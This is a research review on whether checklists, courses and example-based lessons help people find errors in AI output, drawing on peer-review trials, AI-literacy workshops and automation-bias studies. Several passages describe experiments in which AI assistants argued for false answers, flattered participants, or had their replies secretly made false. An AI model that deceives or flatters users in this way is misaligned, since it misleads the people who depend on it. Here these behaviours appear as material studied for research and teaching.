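For many jobs this may not matter, because the checklist can stay on the screen. But reviewers still have to keep using it properly, and they may not. Even in a single session, a few of Braz and colleagues' participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing their review.

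The closest evidence on what happens when a checklist is taken away comes from a small debugging experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Instructions with worked examples still helped students who no longer had the instructions in front of them, while general steps helped much less. If checklists work the same way, people will remember little from the items alone and more from seeing each item applied to a real case. COBPeer's training included such cases, so it would be a good way to test this. Researchers could train all participants, let only half use the tool in the test, and include some errors that no item mentions.

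## Do courses in critical evaluation improve error detection?

A course in critical evaluation should enable people to judge work without a checklist. The clearest long-run test of this comes from the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), which relies on outside researchers and doctors to review submitted papers. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared trained and untrained BMJ reviewers by sending both groups the same papers with planted errors. These reviewers were not novices, but their training was at least as long as many reviewers of AI output will get.

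### The BMJ trial

The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, each about a way of organising clinical work, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They randomly divided 607 reviewers into three groups, and everyone reviewed the first paper. Then one group attended a one-day workshop on what the editors wanted from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received the same material as a home-study package with five exercises. The control group received no training. All three groups received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

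On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, and the groups hardly differed. This is how many they found afterwards:

| Training | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Home package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error out of every nine, but they still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors. The home package worked at least as well as the workshop and was cheaper to provide.

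By the third paper, the trained groups' lead had shrunk from 1.0 to 0.7 errors for the home package and from 0.8 to 0.5 for the workshop. After adjusting for scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons, Schroter and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent. This overstates how much the benefit faded, since more than half of the lead remained. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors on the third paper than on the second, and the gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more.

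They may have learned something from reviewing two faulty papers, or the third paper may have been easier. If it was easier, the trained reviewers could have forgotten part of the course without scoring lower. Everyone received the papers in the same order, so the trial can't separate these explanations. Some reviewers also dropped out, and those who stopped after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.1 compared with 2.7).

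### Why trained reviewers rejected more papers

Training had a more lasting effect on the reviewers' verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of the home-package group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third paper, the figures were 91% for the home-package group and 74% for the untrained group.

All the test papers were bad enough to deserve rejection, so the trial could not measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often reviewers reject sound papers. A lower threshold for rejecting any paper could explain the whole difference. For example, if untrained reviewers would have rejected 20% of sound papers, and training only lowered their threshold enough to raise rejections of faulty papers from 76% to 92%, trained reviewers would have rejected about 44% of sound papers.

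The error counts are harder to explain this way, because a reviewer had to name an error to get credit for it. Still, a harsher reviewer probably makes more complaints, and some will match a planted error. Schroter and colleagues did not report how many complaints were unfounded.

Many of the reviewers who recommended rejection had good grounds. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the trial, found that more than 60% of them had spotted a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of reviewers who did not reject the paper. Reviewers caught this error more often than any other. Some may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to condemn a paper, in which case the counts understate what they could find.

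The trial also did not test whether the training carried over to other kinds of study, because the course and all three test papers were about randomised trials.

### Other courses for peer reviewers

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked for every randomised trial of training for people who review papers or grant applications. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) covers ten trials of methods including workshops, mentoring, videos and written feedback, and rates how certain each finding is.

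| Training | Outcome | Effect | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer training (1 trial) | Errors found | 3.25 of 9, compared with 2.7 without training | Low |
| Reviewer training (6 trials) | Ratings of review quality | Little or none | Low |
| Emailed reminders to use reporting checklists (2 trials) | Completeness of the papers | Little or none | Moderate |
| Individual feedback on scoring (1 trial) | Agreement between grant reviewers | Little or none | Low |
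| Video course (1 trial) | Agreement between grant reviewers | Unclear | Very low |

The finding about errors almost certainly comes from the BMJ trial's third paper, so it is not independent support for that trial. The untrained reviewers' average is the same, and the number of reviewers, 418, is the smallest that *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, gives for any of the three papers. But Cochrane's analysis provides some evidence that a small benefit lasted eight or nine months rather than fading completely. With the two trained groups apparently combined, trained reviewers found an average of 0.55 more errors than untrained reviewers on the last test, and the 95% confidence interval (0.20 to 0.90) excludes zero.

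The low rating means better trials could easily change the estimate. Most of the ten trials were small, and Cochrane doubts whether their measures of review quality were valid. Even valid quality ratings would be a weak substitute for counting the errors found, since a reviewer can write a polite, well-organised review and still miss a fatal flaw.

Whether a course longer than a day would work is still an open question. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews. But Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, followed 306 experienced reviewers of a specialty journal for four years, during which editors rated 2,856 of their reviews. No type of formal training or experience predicted how well they did, according to *Peer Review*, a later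 overview. Neither the earlier research nor this study was a trial, and reviewers chosen by the same journal may differ too little in ability for training to show an effect.

### Teaching pupils to question a chatbot

The BMJ course taught reviewers how a sound trial works and where it can go wrong. Courses on AI output tend to teach people about the tool rather than the subject they are checking. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop of this kind with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*.

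The workshop covered how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why even fluent answers need checking. The class discussed common problems in chatbot answers. Then small groups received a goal and a prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They tried it, judged the result, and improved the prompt or asked a follow-up question if necessary. None of these exercises used the science problems in the later test.

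Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not each did six science exercises with a chatbot. Every exercise came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling the pupils, so that the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked further questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

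| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a further question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop had its largest effect on asking further questions, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. Among workshop pupils who had accepted incomplete prompts, asking further questions was associated with final answers about five points better. There was no such association among the other pupils, which suggests that the workshop also improved what pupils asked. But this is a guess, because nobody recorded the conversations.

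It is less clear whether pupils became better at recognising a bad prompt. The workshop group's d′ for telling incomplete prompts from complete ones was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem they had noticed.

The pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers are the closest measure of error detection. Pupils in both groups were more likely to call an answer correct if it came from a complete prompt, and this difference was larger in the workshop group. The odds ratio between complete and incomplete prompts was about 2.5 times as high in that group, which corresponds very roughly to half a standard deviation of d′. This would mean that the workshop group got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and not just more suspicious.

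Clerc and colleagues' graph shows how often pupils called an answer correct, but their text describes the same result as the pupils' accuracy. If the text is right, the larger difference could mean that workshop pupils improved mostly on good answers. The analysis also includes only answers to prompts that pupils had accepted, and the two groups had accepted different prompts.

The groups were not randomised either. Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, and nobody tested the pupils' science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker than average, their absence would have raised the workshop group's average score even if the workshop had taught nothing. The difference in final scores was only about one point.

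The workshop also dealt with incomplete answers, a fairly mild kind of error that a pupil can often fix by asking the chatbot for more. Further questions can fail to expose a false answer, as in the moon-survival task, where participants questioned a chatbot and let it convince them. Clerc and colleagues say that their workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, and the test did not measure that skill.

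### When a lesson only makes people more suspicious

A much shorter lesson had a worse result. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students, aged 18 or 19, to read one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer text, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how the model works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes.

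The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions and decided whether to use each answer. Four of the solutions were wrong. The errors were natural and looked trustworthy at first. One solution gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams.

| | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer text | 51% | 37% | 0.37 |
| Control text | 44% | 19% | 0.73 |

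The d′ values are calculated from the group averages. The longer text did not significantly increase rejections of wrong answers, but it almost doubled rejections of correct ones, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations. The version of d′ for curves of unequal width, with s = 0.5, is also slightly lower for the students who read the longer text. The sample is too small to show that the lesson damaged their judgment, but the results suggest that it made them more suspicious without making them better at finding errors.

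Puppart and Aru doubt that general suspicion explains the result, because suspicion should also have led students to reject more wrong answers. But students did reject more wrong answers, by seven percentage points, and a trial with 36 people was too small to distinguish a rise of that size, or a much larger one, from chance.

Students who rejected a wrong answer also had to solve the puzzle themselves, choosing from four options, and they got it right in only 22 of 69 cases. They knew more about ChatGPT after the lesson, but it had taught them nothing about the puzzles. After a course on how AI systems fail, people who can't do the work under review may likewise be unable to correct the errors they catch.

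Other short lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text made people less likely both to follow wrong AI advice and to ignore correct advice. The experiment used a simulated AI system, and people may trust ChatGPT differently.

Training people to recognise AI-made pictures has also produced mixed results. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) notes that such training often makes people more sceptical of real pictures as well. But the study found that a brief lesson from experts on telltale visual flaws improved intelligence analysts' accuracy on real pictures. Unlike general warnings about AI, the lesson gave them specific things to look for.

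### Learning which questions to ask

A course could also teach people when not to rely on an AI system. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested two short lessons about using ChatGPT for health questions. The 592 participants were Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. One group watched an animation, another saw a set of images with the same messages, and a control group saw neither.

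Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). For higher-risk questions, such as whether their symptoms meant they should see a doctor, the average was 2.4 after the animation, 2.7 after the images and 3.1 in the control group. For lower-risk questions, such as what a blood test measures, all three averages were about 3.9.

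The lessons made people more cautious about risky questions without putting them off the others. This is more useful than general suspicion, but the lessons had covered which kinds of question were risky, so participants may have just repeated what they had learned. Trust in ChatGPT was also lower, at 2.6 after the animation and 2.8 after the images, compared with 3.2 in the control group.

Participants rated their intentions but never had to judge an answer from ChatGPT, so the trial did not measure error detection. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that a change in intentions may not change behaviour. The lower trust could also be a drawback if it leads people who do ask ChatGPT a question to dismiss a correct answer.

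### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Even after a much longer course, people who know the subject remain vulnerable to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

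The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

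Doctors who received the flawed recommendations averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received unchanged advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If these scores cover all six patients and the harm was limited to the three with flawed advice, the difference for those three was about twice as large. The first choice of diagnosis was right in 76% of cases among doctors given the partly flawed advice and 90.5% among those given the unchanged advice.

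The trial shows that a serious weakness remained after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have done worse. Lay people would have had less chance than these doctors of recognising a wrong diagnosis, whatever they had learned about AI.

The 14-point difference may also exaggerate how far wrong advice misled the doctors. The comparison group had correct advice for every patient, which probably raised its score, so some of the difference may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed either a third group without ChatGPT or a record of each doctor's diagnosis before they saw the recommendation. A follow-up with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM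 Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt to scrutinise the advice more closely.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked the likely diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They seemed to know that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Again, there was no comparison group without the lecture.

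### Self-rated and measured skill

Many courses on AI are judged by how much participants say they learned, and by that standard they do very well. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a three-hour workshop in Taiwan. Fifth-year medical students practised writing prompts, learned about errors in clinical reasoning, and compared ChatGPT's answers with those in medical reference works.

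The 139 students who completed both questionnaires rated their AI literacy at 3.57 out of 5 before the workshop and 4.23 straight after it, an increase of 0.98 standard deviations. Their ratings for evaluating AI, the part closest to error detection, rose by 0.93 standard deviations. But the students were not asked to find any errors, and the study had no comparison group. The instructors who ran the workshop also assessed it, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The researchers describe the results as changes in perceived competence and recommend performance tests.

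That questionnaire was adapted from the Meta AI Literacy Scale, as was the one in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of a role-playing game about how language models learn. The study's questionnaire includes the statement "I realize if AI is influencing me in my everyday decisions." People can't reliably rate themselves on this, because they don't know about the influence they failed to notice. A question about catching AI errors has the same flaw, because people don't know how many errors they missed.

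Self-ratings predicted performance poorly in the studies that measured both. In the French school, pupils' scores on a questionnaire about their perceptions of AI had almost no correlation with their final scores on the science exercises (0.01), and neither did their scores on a more general questionnaire about how well they monitored their own thinking (0.04). In Estonia, students who read the longer text rated how much they had learned about using ChatGPT wisely 0.76 standard deviations higher than the control group did, but they rejected more of its correct answers.

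About four in five of the BMJ reviewers who took either course also expected their reviews to improve. When editors rated the reviews of the second paper on a five-point scale, the home-package group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group, and the workshop group scored 0.16 points higher. Both differences were smaller than the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

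A course could even do harm if it made people so confident of spotting errors that they checked less carefully. None of these trials tested that, but Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than others did. An employer choosing a course should therefore give little weight to feedback forms and test staff on AI-written reports instead.

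## Does seeing examples of failed AI output help?

The text that made Estonian students reject more of ChatGPT's correct answers included screenshots of its mistakes. Showing people a system's failures can lower their overall trust in it, even if the errors have no recognisable pattern, but it can also make them doubt good answers. Trainers can instead use examples to teach people where a particular system tends to fail, so that they know which answers to check. This only works if the errors have a pattern that people can recognise.

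### Lessons on where a model fails

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to produce such lessons automatically:

1. People do a task with and without an AI system's help. The researchers record who is right and how often people use the AI's answer.
2. A program groups similar items and looks for groups where people would do better if they relied on the AI more, or less, than they do now.
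3. A language model describes each group in plain words, such as uncongested highways at night. The program then finds items that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the model revises it.
4. Trainees take a lesson on each group. They try one example with the AI's answer available and learn whether they and the AI were right. Then they see the description of the group, advice to use or ignore the AI there, and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

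The lessons improved accuracy in a test with blurred photos of roads. About 50 people in each group had to say whether a photo contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition system. Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had not. They also used the AI's answer more often (26% compared with 17%), so the lessons didn't simply make them suspicious.

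It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. A simpler course with examples and feedback, but no descriptions, led to 80.4% accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this was not significantly better than no lessons. But it was only 2.2 points below the full course, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

With a language model, the lessons had no effect. People answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. They scored 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without. People working alone scored 53% and GPT-3.5 alone 73%, and Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this wide gap left little for the lessons to improve. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included a statement that it could not answer the question, which was already a warning. Everyone, including the group without lessons, had also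 read a summary of the AI's accuracy overall and by question type.

### Which failures are worth teaching?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why the lessons had failed with a language model. They first checked whether its errors had any pattern to teach, using two measures. Suppose G is the set of questions that fit a pattern, W is the set the model got wrong, and C is the set it got right. Then:

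coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

The bars mean "the number of questions in", and ∩ means "that are also in". Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers for each right one within the pattern. Here is an invented example, in which a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong:

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
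|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that convert units | 40 | 60 | 40/200 = 20% | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| Long questions | 150 | 450 | 150/200 = 75% | 150/450 = 0.33 |

A warning about long questions would cover most errors, but three out of four answers to long questions are right. The warning about unit conversions is more precise but misses 80% of errors. The right level for each measure depends on the task, since a doctor may want a warning even if the model is usually right. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning at least one in three answers is wrong.

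Some patterns met this standard. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill they require, five skills met it for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, one skill met it and accounted for 11.2% of errors. The researchers excluded one skill with zero accuracy from these counts as an outlier.

Coverage also limits what a lesson can achieve. If a reviewer flags every answer that fits a pattern and nothing else, their hit rate equals the pattern's coverage. Someone who had learned to recognize GPT-4o's one weak skill perfectly would catch 11.2% of its errors. In the invented example, the warning about unit conversions gives a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 7.5% (60 of 800), so d′ is about 0.6. The warning about long questions gives 75% and 56%, so d′ is about 0.5. Reviewers would need to examine the answers themselves to do much better.

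Another possible reason for the null result is that the lessons described the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well automatically written descriptions matched the known weak areas. Descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged between 2.4 and 3.1 across seven combinations of model and question set. The lowest scores were for the two sets of questions from MMLU, the collection on which the lessons had failed. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with averages between 2.9 and 4.5.

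### Predicting a failure is not finding an error

Stringham and colleagues also argued that the earlier experiment had measured the wrong thing. A person may know that the AI is likely to be wrong about a question but use its answer anyway because they can't work out a better one. So the researchers tested whether people could predict when the AI would fail.

Twenty people looked at 20 MMLU questions and, for each one, said they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and went through the same questions again. Eighteen predicted the AI's successes and failures better the second time, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

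The gain varied greatly by subject:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Most of the subjects on which people improved appeared by name in the lessons. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description from the lessons to questions it did not fit. A lesson about a model's weaknesses can therefore make people confidently wrong about its other abilities.

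The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same questions twice. This is more likely because correct predictions also rose, from 0% to 63%, on questions that matched none of the taught failure patterns. The patterns can't directly explain that rise. People may just have become more willing to commit to an answer.

The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried paid online workers, but in the last pilot they trusted only two of six workers to have understood the task. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it, which is encouraging for novices, but the group without it was too small to be sure.

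Even if people did get better at predicting failures, that would not mean they could find errors. They can predict a failure from the type of question alone, without reading the answer, but to find an error they have to decide whether a particular answer is wrong and say where. At an error ratio of 0.5, two out of three answers that fit the pattern are right, so a reviewer who has learned the pattern knows which answers to check but still has to work out which ones are wrong.

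Overruling the AI on all of those questions could lower a novice's score. The AI would be right on 67% of them, while people working alone in the MMLU experiment got 53% of questions right. Mozannar and colleagues' method tries to avoid this by looking for groups of questions where people do better than the AI, but a novice may have few of those. Lessons on where a model fails are more useful to someone who can send doubtful answers to an expert.

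### Watching an assistant give wrong answers

People who can't learn where a system fails might still stop trusting one that keeps failing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

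Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive this feedback or not. They also made the test of trust harder by choosing, for the fifth question, the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how often people switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

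| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, fifth question answered with high confidence | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, fifth question answered with high confidence | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence, even though the instructions had warned people that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically. People who got feedback learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong. But in the first experiment, it still persuaded most of them on the last question, which they were unsure about.

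People without feedback noticed some errors but did not become less trusting of the next answer. In the second experiment's first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 53% of its answers if it was always wrong and 83% if it was always right. Afterwards, on a seven-point scale of how often the assistant had been incorrect, they rated the one that was always wrong 4.0 and the one that was always right 3.0.

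The feedback mostly taught people how far to trust the assistant, not how to tell its true answers from its false ones. On the last question of the first experiment, they accepted 82% of its false answers and 76% of its true ones, so their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, was about zero. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Distrusting everything an assistant says works well if it is always wrong but poorly if it is usually right.

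People did resist false claims better when they were confident in their own answer. Jones and colleagues combined the results for AI assistants from all four experiments, using only conversations where the assistant's record could not affect whether its answer was true. Among people who had been 50% confident, true answers were only about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones. Among those who had been 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to mislead. Novices are often unsure of their own answers, so they are probably more like the 50% group.

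The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisors and gave everyone feedback. On the last question, an AI advisor persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, who were other participants, the figures were 51% and 45%. Trust in the AI started high and fell when people saw it fail. This suggests trainers should show new users some failures, with the right answers, before they get used to accepting everything.

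These results apply only to a limited extent, because the assistant was instructed to persuade, using false claims if necessary, whereas an ordinary AI system usually tries to be correct. The assistant was also more successful when its first message included flattery, although the experiments did not show that the flattery caused this. Prebunking games, which show players weakened examples of manipulation, might help people notice such tactics.

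Ordinary use gives people few failures to learn from. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, someone who sees five of its answers has a 77% chance of seeing no errors. A trainer would therefore have to select failures to show, which could lead trainees to think failures are common. Showing them alongside a typical number of correct answers would give trainees a more accurate sense of how often the assistant fails, but it would take longer.

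### Showing people a system's limits

A demonstration of how easily a system goes wrong may work better than a few examples. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and an AI system that judges whether a picture of a skin mark shows melanoma. This was an image classifier, not a language model. Before rating 15 of its predictions, participants received one of five introductions:

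- no examples
- two examples where the system was confident
- two examples where it was unsure
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction

Only the last introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's real performance. Showing two unsure predictions had no reliable effect. The set of 15 cases people saw had a larger effect than any introduction.

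Participants' ratings also didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that experience without feedback teaches people little about an AI system's reliability. However, Ventura and colleagues asked people how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, and people hardly distinguished between the two. Trust ratings like these are a poor substitute for asking people to find errors.

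### Giving children false answers

Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, let pupils discover failures for themselves. In their workshops, 115 pupils aged about 8 to 18 built and tested their own chatbots. During each test, a separate AI model graded the pupil's instructions for the chatbot. If the instructions were vague, unspecific or inconsistent, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be false but just as fluent, and nothing on the screen revealed this. Pupils could have a second AI model check the facts in a reply, or compare the replies of two models.

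Middle and high school pupils rated their awareness of hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible, significantly higher after the workshop. But all of the pupils saw the false answers, and the workshop also taught them about hallucinations directly, so the study can't separate the effect of the false answers from that of the teaching. A higher self-rating is also poor evidence of skill, as the Estonian students showed.

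The system stopped giving false answers once a pupil had written clear instructions, so pupils may also have concluded that good instructions prevent errors. A real chatbot can be wrong even when its instructions are clear. Giving every pupil the same share of false answers, whatever they had written, would avoid this problem.

Pupils who knew that a chatbot gave false answers did not always call it untrustworthy. Of 34 chatbots that middle school pupils built for hobbies, 10 were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil who had made such a chatbot considered both it and another chatbot trustworthy "because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". Before lessons about trust can work, pupils may need to understand that a chatbot can do what its maker intended and still give wrong answers.

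### Telling AI text from human text

Examples with feedback can teach people to recognize AI-generated text, but that may not be the skill a reviewer needs. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. In each pair, one passage was by a person and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. People who learned the right answer after each pair identified 65.1% correctly, while those who got no feedback until the end identified 55.4%.

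Every pair contained exactly one AI passage, so general suspicion can't explain this difference. Sensitivity (d′), calculated as √2 × z(share correct) for a choice between two items, was about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. Only the feedback group improved during the task. Frequent AI users did no better than infrequent users.

The feedback seems to have corrected false beliefs. People expected AI text to be stiff and formal, and they tended to assume that a person wrote the more readable passage, but they found the AI passage more readable about 70% of the time. Without feedback, people were wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain. Milička and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that compared three kinds of short training for the same task. Only training with examples had a significant effect.

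Reviewers of AI output already know that an AI wrote it and need to find out whether it is right. The signs that distinguish AI text from human text are mostly stylistic, and a model writes in much the same style whether its facts are true or false. The researchers had even told GPT-4o that its passages did not need to be factually correct. A person could become very good at telling AI text from human text and still miss a wrong dose in a medical summary.

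The experiment suggests that people can learn from examples without being told what to look for. This would help them find errors only if the wrong answers had something visible in common, as invented references do. The experiment tested people only while they were getting feedback, so it does not show whether the skill lasted.

### How lessons go stale

Lessons about a model's failures can become outdated when a new model replaces it. On the school maths problems, five skills warranted a warning for GPT-3.5, but only one did for GPT-4o. Someone who had learned all five warnings and then switched to GPT-4o would have distrusted it on at least four skills that no longer warranted a warning.

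Warnings based on an old model's errors cause more false alarms when a new model makes those errors less often. Suppose reviewers have learned to watch for a pattern, and the ratio of wrong to right answers that fit it falls from 0.5 to 0.05 with the new model. A reviewer who still rejects every answer that fits the pattern now rejects 20 right answers for each wrong one, up from two.

The way models argue also changes from one model to the next. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 while Jones and colleagues were still running their experiments, so they used GPT-5 for the last one. On the questions that both models discussed, GPT-4.5 gave in during 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer, while GPT-5 never gave in across 702 conversations. GPT-5 also flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, but it made more misleading statements when arguing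 for a false answer. A lesson based on GPT-4.5 that taught people to push back, or to be wary of flattery, would have been less useful with GPT-5. Skill at recognising AI text also becomes less useful as models change. Milička and colleagues cite earlier research that found GPT-3's writing harder to detect than GPT-2's.

Language models can easily write new descriptions, but someone first has to establish which of the new model's answers are wrong. This gets harder as models improve. To collect 50 errors from a model that is wrong 1% of the time, a trainer would have to check about 5,000 answers. It is easier to test whether an old warning still applies. The trainer can give the new model 30 questions that fit the pattern and have an expert mark the answers. At an error ratio of 0.5 (one wrong answer for every two right ones), about ten should be wrong. If only one is, the trainer can probably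 drop the warning.

Lessons that teach people how to check AI output should stay useful longer than lessons about which subjects a model handles badly. For example, looking up a reference shows whether it exists, whichever model produced it. No trial has compared how useful the two kinds of lesson remain after the model changes, but researchers could run one by training people on one model's output and testing them on its successor's.

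## Do prebunking games show how to make training last?

A lesson can also lose its value because people forget it. Few trials with AI output have retested people weeks later, but misinformation researchers have done so repeatedly. They use prebunking, which prepares people for misleading messages in advance rather than correcting false beliefs afterwards, as debunking does.

Prebunking games apply inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination. An inoculation begins with a warning that someone may try to mislead you, which should make you want to resist. Then it shows you a weakened example of the misleading message and how to rebut it. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) treats the weakened example as essential, so a list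 of tips doesn't count as inoculation.

Early inoculations each protected a single belief. Many newer ones teach the techniques people use to mislead others, because the same few techniques appear in false stories about very different topics.

### How Bad News works

Bad News is a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news business and tries to gain followers, choosing what to do at each step, such as which false story to share. The game ends if the player's credibility meter falls to zero.

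Each of the six levels teaches one technique: impersonating a person or organisation, using emotional language, turning groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling (baiting people into an angry reaction). The stories are made up and often silly, which makes them a weakened dose.

Researchers usually test the game with a survey inside it. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022), 1,216 players rated nine social media posts from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable) before and after playing. Six were real posts that each used one of the techniques, one was a false claim about the coronavirus, and two were genuine news. The average rating of the seven misleading posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22 (0.37 standard deviations). Ratings of the genuine news also fell, from 5.35 to 5.18 (0.10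 standard deviations).

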